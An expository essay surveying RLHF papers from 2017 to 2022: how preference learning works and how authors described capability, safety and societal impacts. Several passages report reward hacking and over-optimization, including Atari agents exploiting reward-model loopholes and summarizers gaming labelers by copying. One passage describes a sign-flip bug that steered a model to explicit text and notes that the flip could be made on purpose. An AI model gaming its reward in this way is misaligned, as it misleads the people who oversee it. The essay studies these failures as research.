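# How human-feedback papers from 2017 to 2022 described their own capability and societal impacts

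## How training on human preferences works, and where papers discuss their own effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that this network rates highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method could train systems to play video games and control simulated robots. By 2022, both laboratories and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, were using it to train text assistants. It has since become a standard stage in building chatbots.

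In their papers, the researchers described how they expected the method to affect AI and society. They gave reasons for pursuing it, suggested uses and, from 2020 on, often listed harms. These passages show what they were willing to say in print about its effects. Much of what they expected follows from how the method works.

### Why some tasks have no reward that anyone can program

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. A system, called the policy, acts, a reward function turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high numbers become more frequent. A video game already keeps score, so the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks that have no such score. A program would have to compute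 the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "the table is clean" that way. An engineer could use a simpler reward, such as a point for every object that leaves the table, but the robot could earn those points by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

The quality of text is also hard to measure. Researchers have long scored machine-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) called such measures rough proxies for quality. A summary can share nearly all its words with the human-written one and still reverse who did what to whom.

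The obvious alternative to training on preferences is to train the system to imitate human demonstrations. This requires people who can do the task, and Christiano and colleagues gave the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, whose movements a person can judge but can hardly demonstrate. For text, a different weakness of imitation is the usual training objective, which makes human-written examples as probable as possible under the model. Stiennon and colleagues noted that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a poor choice among synonyms, and that it pushes the model to copy bad examples along with good ones.

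For many useful tasks, only a person can supply an accurate training signal, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) write in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. But a reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to grade all of it would be too expensive. Preference learning, or training an AI system from people's judgments of which output is better, reduces this expense by having people grade a small sample and a network grade the rest.

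### From comparisons to a score

The first step is to collect comparisons. A labeler, a person paid to compare, rank or write outputs for training, sees two short clips of a robot moving, or two summaries of the same post, and picks one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking for scores out of ten, which seem more informative than comparisons, but two good labelers would use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

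The second step is to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs to predict which one a person would prefer. For text, researchers usually take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "preference model" instead.

Scores and choices are different kinds of data, so something has to connect them. The link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

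P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, use exactly this conversion to interpret their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

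The percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, so a score means nothing by itself, and researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Researchers fit the network by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. If the network scores the labeler's choice one point above the alternative, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the alternative one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The details vary between papers. Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each clip and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to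 follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

The formula includes the output but not the person judging it. When labelers disagree, the reward model learns something like their average preference, and it reproduces any blind spots they share. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of "human values."

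### Training against the score

In the third step, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method is affordable because nobody has to read these outputs. Researchers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process.

A reward model is only an estimate of human preferences, fitted to a limited sample of outputs. A policy trained against it for long enough will find outputs that score well for reasons no labeler would endorse. The reward model's score then rises while real human approval falls, which is called over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues optimized against one of their reward models so heavily that its scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

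The standard defence is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In place of the raw score r, the policy trains on

R = r − β log(π/π₀),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much drift costs. Take β = 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. If training has made some summary a thousand times more probable than before, the logarithm is about 6.9 and the summary loses 0.69 points. It has to score at least that much better than an output whose probability has not changed, or the change was not worth making. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

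Ziegler and colleagues also gave a formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to other outputs. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so small errors in the reward model can have a large effect.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores deserve some trust. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated words.

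Even with the penalty, a model trained on human preferences can get worse at tasks the labelers never looked at, such as translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a term that also covers the money a developer spends to make a model aligned. Alignment here means making a model do what its designers or users intend, though definitions vary. Stiennon and colleagues wrote of the designer's preferences and Ouyang and colleagues of the user's intentions, while Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless".

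### The papers

Seven papers cover the method's development from Atari games to InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The last column of the table shows whether each paper has a section with a title such as "Broader impacts".

| Date | Organization | Paper | Task | Labelled impact statement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Christiano and colleagues | Atari games, simulated robots | No |
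| September 2019 | OpenAI | Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing text in a given style; summaries | No |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Yes |
| September 2021 | OpenAI | Wu and colleagues | Summaries of whole books | Yes |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | Askell and colleagues | General text assistant | Yes |
| December 2021 | OpenAI | Nakano and colleagues | Answering questions by searching the web | No, but the discussion covers impacts under other titles |
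| March 2022 | OpenAI | Ouyang and colleagues | Following written instructions | Yes |

Anthropic and DeepMind published accounts of further assistants later in 2022.

### Where authors speak of consequences

The introduction and the discussion or conclusion of a machine learning paper are natural places to describe what the work might lead to. The introduction explains why the problem deserves attention. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons within a few lines of each other: solving the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and it would help with worries that AI systems pursue objectives that differ from ours. The discussion or conclusion explains what the results mean. Ziegler and colleagues used theirs to call the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective" and then discussed each in turn.

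The third place is the broader-impact statement, where authors discuss the ethical and societal consequences of their research. It became common after NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required one in 2020.

Introductions lean towards benefits because they have to persuade readers that the work is worth doing, while impact statements are more or less expected to cover harms. We therefore can't infer much from how few harms the 2017 and 2019 papers list, since they predate the convention of including impact statements.

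Reading only the labelled statements would also miss some of the discussion. Nakano and colleagues have no section called "Broader impacts", but they say in their introduction that they will discuss them, and they do so in sections on perceived truthfulness, bias and the risks of live web access. Wu and colleagues have a labelled statement, but it is short, partly because it refers readers to the one from 2020.

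### Usefulness, harm and competition

The effects that matter for judging the authors' foresight fall into three groups. The first is capability effects, meaning any effects of the research that let AI systems do more, or make them more useful or cheaper at the same quality. The definition includes price because much of this work is about reducing costs. When Christiano and colleagues reported that they had cut the cost of human oversight enough to make it practical, they described a capability effect as well as a safety one.

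The second group is harm to society, which includes misuse, bias, lost jobs and misplaced trust. The third is competition between AI developers, including any pressure to release systems sooner or to spend less on safety. A word search is little help in finding discussion of competition, because "competitive" appears often in the papers but means "performing about as well as", as when Nakano and colleagues describe performance "competitive with humans".

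The groups overlap, and sometimes a single sentence belongs to two of them. Stiennon and colleagues warned that by improving machines' ability to do what only people could do before, they were making it more likely that many jobs would be automated. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that models that follow intentions better are also easier to misuse. In both sentences, the harm results directly from the capability.

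Safety and usefulness are even harder to separate. Askell and colleagues defined alignment to include helpfulness, so a model that does its job better is to that extent better aligned, and also a better product. Ouyang and colleagues made a case for alignment research that is equally a case for a cheaper way to get a more valuable model. Under a heading about the cost of alignment, they reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase", and inferred that alignment was at the time a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

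Their remarks on the alignment tax come closer to the third group. They wrote that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", because people would have a reason to use models that are less aligned and more capable. This argument applies especially to a developer with rivals, but they don't mention rivals in the sentence. It counts as a statement about capability and safety. Whether it also counts as one about competition depends on how much the reader infers.

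## 2017 to 2019: from games and simulated robots to language models

Researchers had trained machines on human judgments before 2017. In their paper that year, Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen such projects and said their algorithm took the same basic approach as two of them. Those two had dealt with small problems, such as controlling a device with four degrees of freedom, and their designers had chosen by hand which features the reward could depend on. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, using it on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games with no hand-picked features.

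### Backflips and Atari games

The team ran its main tests on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used afterwards to measure its performance. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a short description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each and picked the clip "in which better things happen". They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

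On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to a system trained on the true reward. In other tests, a program stood in for the human and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true reward. The paper suggests this may be because the learned reward gives credit for behavior that usually leads up to success, which makes it easier to learn from.

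Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system improved a lot in most games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the system learned better from human judgments than from the game's own score. An untrained player almost never overtakes another car by accident, so the score gives it nothing to learn from, whereas the labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

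These tests show that preferences can replace a reward that already exists. In the paper's best-known result, though, a simulated one-legged robot learned a behavior for which nobody had written a reward. From 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, it learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro player learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. There is no score to check these behaviors against, so the evidence is video. One of the paper's stated aims was a method that non-experts could use, but the authors gave this feedback themselves, so the backflip doesn't show that a non-expert could teach it in an hour.

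Christiano and colleagues say in their abstract that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. The Atari figures are consistent with this. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%. In the abstract of the conference version, they put the share at about 0.1%.

### One obstacle and two reasons to remove it

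Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work in the first two paragraphs of their introduction. The first was that if systems could learn tasks whose goals are hard to specify, this could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

The second reason concerns the same difficulty. A system will optimize whatever simplified reward it gets, and the paper said that this underlies recent concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. It cited three sources, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence. If people could communicate their actual objectives to AI systems, the paper said, it would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

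Both reasons concern the same obstacle, so the experiments don't separate them. A robot that learns to do backflips from human feedback is evidence for both. The requirements for the method aren't specific to safety either. A safety researcher and a company selling robots would both want a method that works where people can recognize good behavior but not demonstrate it, can be used by non-experts, scales to large problems and needs little feedback.

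In the experiment from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) that bears most directly on misalignment, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score, and that repeated the same rally endlessly. The paper concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

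Their conclusion is mostly about usefulness. They called the results "a step towards practical applications of deep RL to complex real-world tasks". Only the last sentence returns to values, where they wrote that in the long run, learning a task from human preferences should be no harder than learning it from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems can work "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". The reasoning seems to be that if a programmed reward is easier to use, people will use it even where it is wrong, so making preference learning easier contributes to safety.

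The paper has no impact statement and mentions no potential harm from the method other than misalignment. It mentions relations between companies only in the acknowledgments, which thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting and encouraging the collaboration.

The companies' blog posts emphasize safety much more than the paper's abstract does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) begins by saying that removing the need for people to write goal functions is a step towards safe AI, because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behavior. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that DeepMind was working with OpenAI because safety research needs to be open and collaborative so that as many people as possible adopt the best practices. The paper's abstract doesn't mention misalignment, and someone who read only the abstract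 would take the work for a more efficient way to train agents on complex goals rather than a safety project.

### What the judgments cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a reward model on a small sample of human judgments cut the amount of human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000.

A footnote in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) lists the cost of training on one Atari game. The machine rented for about $700 a month and training took about a day, so computing cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. A thousand times as much labeling would have cost $36,000 for a single game. According to the paper, reducing the labeling further would save little, because the labels already cost about as much as the computing. Even free labels would only have cut the total from $61 to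 $25.

The $36 estimate is favorable because it leaves out recruiting and checking labelers, and because an Atari clip takes only seconds to judge. A news story from the same week, The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), noted that tasks like cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback and could be expensive. When Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language, they also faced the cost of checking labelers. They had to use test questions to find reliable workers and then discard the answers, which they reported can easily outnumber the labels the reward model needs in a short training run.

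### Demonstrations and loopholes

The two laboratories continued to work together. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to get more information from each hour of human work. A comparison has two main answers, so it provides about one bit of information, and a person making comparisons provides only a few hundred bits an hour. A demonstration provides far more, so the team had an expert play each game a few times, trained the system to imitate the expert, and then improved it with preferences.

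Combining demonstrations with preferences beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outperformed the human expert in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring.

In most of these experiments a program stood in for the human judge. When people did the judging, they sometimes taught the system the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeler marked down clips in which the character died, though the game has no penalty for dying, and the system became passive. In Pong and Breakout labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the system could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In these cases the system correctly learned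 what people rewarded, which differed from what the game required.

The team also studied over-optimization by freezing reward models from successful runs and using them to train new players from scratch. In three of the games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the player had found loopholes in the reward model. When people kept labeling during training, they could penalize each loophole as it appeared, and the problem did not persist. Ibarz and colleagues called this kind of exploitation a caveat of reward learning and concluded that keeping a person in the loop was effective in preventing it, at least in Atari games. They said nothing about effects on society and justified the research on the practical ground that complex real-world problems don't come with reward functions.

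### An aligned system must not be a worse one

In the same month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a much broader paper that reported no new experiments. It set out a research program for creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which they called the agent alignment problem. They proposed to solve it by scaling up the 2017 method. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, they suggested using AI systems trained on easier tasks to assist the judge, an approach they called recursive reward modeling. For example, a person training a system to write fantasy novels would need help from other systems that summarize the plot and check the grammar.

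They wanted any solution to have three properties, one of which was being "economical". "To defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents", they wrote, training aligned agents should not have drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents. Ouyang and colleagues made the same argument more than three years later, in 2022, using the term "alignment tax".

The requirement affected which methods they favored. They listed several advantages of reward modeling that could help to make it economical. One is that the reward model is separate from the agent, so that whenever someone invents a more capable agent, researchers can plug it in. They then held the alternatives to a similar standard:

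- An agent that imitates people can hardly outperform them, so imitation was "unlikely to be competitive with other strategies" in the longer term.
- An agent that looks only at its immediate reward has less reason to carry out harmful long-term plans, but its performance suffers too.
- An agent that copies an expert's reasoning step by step might be easier to understand and trust, but it might not be "economically competitive".

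In the last two cases, the authors granted that the alternative might be safer in some respect but objected to its performance or cost. They didn't reject these methods outright, and thought some could serve as intermediate steps or components. Still, a group that requires safety techniques to keep up with the most capable methods will tend to develop techniques that also make AI more useful.

"Competitive" here compares one training method with another. Rivalry between developers comes up in a separate passage on how to show outsiders that a system is trustworthy. The authors hoped for "safety certificates", which might be a score on a secret test held by a third party or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. These could demonstrate responsible development and compliance with regulations, and also "defuse competition". The authors didn't explain how, but presumably a developer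 has less reason to cut corners if it can verify that its rivals are being careful. The paper's remark on competition is brief, but it goes further than anything in the 2017 paper.

Leike and colleagues also openly expected a lot from their method. They wrote that reinforcement learning can in principle cover "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer", from ordering food to running a business. In practice, this requires agents that can learn without a well-specified reward. They therefore presented alignment research as a way to get ahead of future bottlenecks in deploying machine learning. In this argument, safety work makes the technology usable, so success in alignment also increases capability, almost by design.

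The paper did not address whose preferences an agent should follow or how to trade off the preferences of different people, leaving these questions outside its scope "despite their obvious importance".

### Five thousand opinions about style

Ziegler and colleagues, three of whom had also co-written the 2017 paper, applied the method to language in 2019. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. In the first two tasks, the model continued a passage from a novel, making the text positive and happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. Labelers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best.

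After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for description. Quadrupling the number of labels made no noticeable difference. In one sample, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model wrote that the constable "stood up and smiled as he saw them, obviously pleased to see them". The researchers also trained a model to score well with a program that had learned to recognize positive product reviews, the obvious substitute for human judges. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

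For summarization, the team collected 60,000 comparisons for each of two sources, news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The team found these results worrying and, on examining the summaries, saw that the models were mostly copying. 98% of the sentences in the news summaries and 71% of those in the Reddit summaries came straight from the source text. Labelers also preferred the source's first three sentences to the trained models' summaries in 60% of comparisons for news and 55% for Reddit.

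The models showed some skill in choosing what to copy, skipping greetings and other preamble, and the authors called them "smart copiers". Copying also kept them truthful. When the authors checked 30 summaries from each of the two sources, 29 and 26 were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained on human-written summaries, which paraphrased more and often got names or facts wrong.

The likely explanation is that the researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't tell them to penalize copying. Copied sentences are quick to verify, so a labeler could work fast by mostly checking for copying. The researchers described a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the labelers evaluated. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post announcing the paper, conceded that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

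This is the same kind of failure as the dropped ball in Pong, but harder to notice. Atari games have a score that researchers can use to detect misleading human feedback. Summaries could only be checked against more human judgment, which was not very consistent. When two of the authors picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The 2020 summarization project made better supervision of labelers a main concern.

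### "Both from a capability and safety perspective"

After describing their work in these words, Ziegler and colleagues gave a separate argument for each half of the claim.

The paper's capability argument is based on faults in existing methods. A model trained only to imitate human text makes mistakes when it writes its own, and more imitation is not enough to correct them. Reinforcement learning (RL) can work on the model's own output, but it needs a reward, and programmed rewards such as ROUGE can make the text worse. Dialogue has both problems. It is hard to say what a conversation should achieve without asking the person in it, and the longer it runs, the more likely the model is to meet situations that its training examples never covered. The paper concludes that supervised training of language models uses human data, and "if we want RL fine-tuning we need human data too".

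The paper's safety argument concerns methods that were still mostly proposals. Besides recursive reward modeling, it named debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which a person uses copies of a system to break a hard question into easier ones. All three are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. They also require people and machines to communicate, and people communicate complex ideas in natural language, so training language models on human preferences was a step towards such supervision. The paper acknowledged that language models were unlikely to be ready for it in full generality, but cited as encouraging one experiment in which debate had improved question answering.

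"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" presents both capability and safety as reasons for doing the work, and names no harm from either. The capability benefits are better text and dialogue, which would come as soon as the method works. The safety benefit is help with supervising advanced systems, which also requires debate or something like it to succeed. If the research got only halfway, it would bring the capability benefits but might not bring the safety ones, a possibility the paper doesn't raise. The motivation stated in OpenAI's post is to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of machines talking to humans.

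### A flipped sign

The paper does describe one way to get harmful output from the method, under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". A bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded text that labelers would dislike. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the model was optimized for the lowest ratings while still writing natural English.

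"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished. The paper called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested a safeguard that would let any labeler halt the training, modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production.

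They drew a good engineering lesson from this but did not discuss how it could be misused. To steer a model away from what people find offensive, a reward model has to learn what that is, so anyone who has the code can deliberately change a sign and steer the model towards it. OpenAI papers discussed this kind of misuse only later.

The question had some practical relevance because the team released code for training the reward model and fine-tuning the language model, along with some of the human labels. For reasons the paper does not give, the public code worked only with a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the trained models the team released were also that size.

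### The same method without the safety argument

In the summer of 2019, two academic groups published similar methods but justified them differently. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), who worked at universities in Darmstadt and Israel with public research funding, wanted to improve summaries. They found the ROUGE metric a poor guide, since human raters disagreed with more than half of its "good" ratings. Using a reward model trained on 2,500 human ratings, they produced summaries that people liked better than those of leading systems, which needed 287,000 pairs of articles and summaries. They thought the idea could also "boost the performance" of reinforcement learning in translation and dialogue. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), at MIT, wanted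 to build chatbots that people enjoy talking to. They argued that asking users to press a button does not scale, and cited the 2017 paper as an example of that approach. Instead, they inferred preferences from the mood of users' replies, the length of conversations and the number of times someone typed "ha". They discussed safety in a narrower sense, saying that developers should be able to test a chatbot before releasing it, in case it has learned to say inappropriate things.

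Neither group presented its work as a step towards controlling more advanced AI. Judging by their papers, better products and cheaper data were reason enough to develop preference learning. That is relevant to the later criticism, which Christiano disputed, that safety researchers had sped up AI progress by working on it. Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper, though they fitted their best reward model with the same formula. But influence ran in both directions, since OpenAI's penalty for drifting from the starting model followed earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The academic projects were also much smaller. The Darmstadt group left its pretrained language model unchanged, partly because further training would have taken too much computing power, whereas the OpenAI team fine-tuned all of GPT-2 and said that it wanted to explore human feedback "more generally and at larger computational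 scale".

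## 2020: the summarization paper and the first required impact statement

OpenAI's next preference-learning paper returned to summarization, with larger models and more careful labeling. Six of its nine authors had also written the 2019 paper. The team submitted the new paper to NeurIPS in 2020, when the conference required all authors to discuss how their work might affect society. The two papers therefore nearly give a before-and-after comparison of how one team described its own impact, although the models also became much stronger in between.

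### What NeurIPS asked for

According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), authors had to discuss the ethical aspects of their research and its possible "future societal consequences", including harms and benefits. The requirement was easy to meet. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said that the section did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that the question did not apply. The organizers also offered sentences for authors to complete, one each on benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

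On the review form, reviewers marked "yes", "no" or "only partially" for whether the authors had addressed broader impact adequately. They also marked whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and were told to keep this separate from their rating of the paper. NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact section, though it could still reject research that it considered unethical. According to the organizers' account, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers that reviewers had flagged but that were otherwise strong. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, which in some cases meant rewriting the impact section. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions that year, so about one in 700 got an ethics review.

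A weak statement therefore carried little risk, and authors seem to have known it. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) reports a survey in which over 75% of submitters believed that the statements were not considered, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. The main pressure to write a good statement was probably that anyone could read it. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* reported that the conference planned to publish the statements with the papers.

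Timing was another weakness. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) pointed out that researchers write the statement after finishing the research, whereas a university ethics board or funding body steps in much earlier. They also warned that statements could be uninformative, biased or overly speculative. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 preference paper, was also a co-author of this one.

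The separate impact section was compulsory for only one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced that authors would instead fill in a checklist, which also covered topics such as limitations and reproducibility. The checklist prompted authors to think about negative impacts, but they could discuss these anywhere in the paper and could answer "no" to some questions. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine. Because the rule was so short-lived, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) treated the 2020 statements as the results of an experiment.

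### Better summaries from a smaller model

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries marked "TL;DR". After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of which concerned relationships. They measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the writer's own, which served as the reference.

In 2019, labelers had rewarded copying, which the researchers didn't want. For the 2020 paper, the team trained labelers more closely. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean on its own, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

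The team released 64,832 comparisons and trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

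Part of this advantage came from length, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. With the lengths set equal, the larger model's preference rate against the references fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

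A bigger reservation is that the imitation-trained models learned from summaries Reddit users had written quickly and without pay, while the feedback models were trained on thousands of hours of paid human judgment. In a fair comparison, labelers would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries for the other models to imitate. The researchers acknowledged this and said it would have been prohibitively expensive. The result therefore shows that preference learning plus a lot of new human data beat a tenfold increase in model size, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of a labeler's time than writing them.

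The team then gave its Reddit-trained models news articles to summarize. On the seven-point scale, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25. A model of the same size that had imitated Reddit summaries averaged 4.41, and one trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, with summaries more than 50% longer than the feedback model's. The feedback model had evidently learned something about summaries in general. But news was a strange test, because an article's first three sentences averaged 6.23, higher than every model and the human-written references, which averaged 5.54. The researchers looked at 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences and found that most of the references had left out a key point or added facts not in the article.

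They also tested how far they could optimize against a reward model by training a series of models, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training led to over-optimization. One over-optimized summary described someone who wanted to take up gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" starting, followed by swearing and a misspelled plea for help. Summaries of unrelated posts used nearly the same phrases. The researchers observed that these summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, and that summaries optimized for the older ROUGE measure stopped improving sooner and at a lower level of quality.

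The work was expensive. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, roughly two minutes or more on each, whereas the contractors who judged Atari clips in 2017 needed three to five seconds.

The conference reviewers mostly discussed these results. In their anonymous reviews, which NeurIPS published under the title *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), they praised the experiments and complained about the lack of new technique. One reviewer noted that many researchers could not afford to build such a system. In the meta-review, which sums up the case for acceptance, NeurIPS cited the strong results and the useful dataset, and did not mention the impact statement.

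### The impact statement, point by point

The statement is about 550 words long and comes at the end of the discussion. Some of its seven paragraphs relate much more closely to the research than others.

The authors began by calling their techniques generic. They said people could use them for any task where humans can judge the output's quality, so the implications were "quite broad". This is true of preference learning, but the experiments support it only a little, since they cover two kinds of English summary. Elsewhere in the discussion, the authors listed dialogue, translation, speech synthesis and music generation as possible uses.

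One reviewer's only comment on the impact section was that the authors should disentangle it from the two earlier papers, by Böhm and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, that had introduced the main ideas. The request was reasonable because almost everything in the statement concerns preference learning as a whole, and the reader can't tell which effects the authors attributed to the new work. The published statement doesn't mention either earlier paper.

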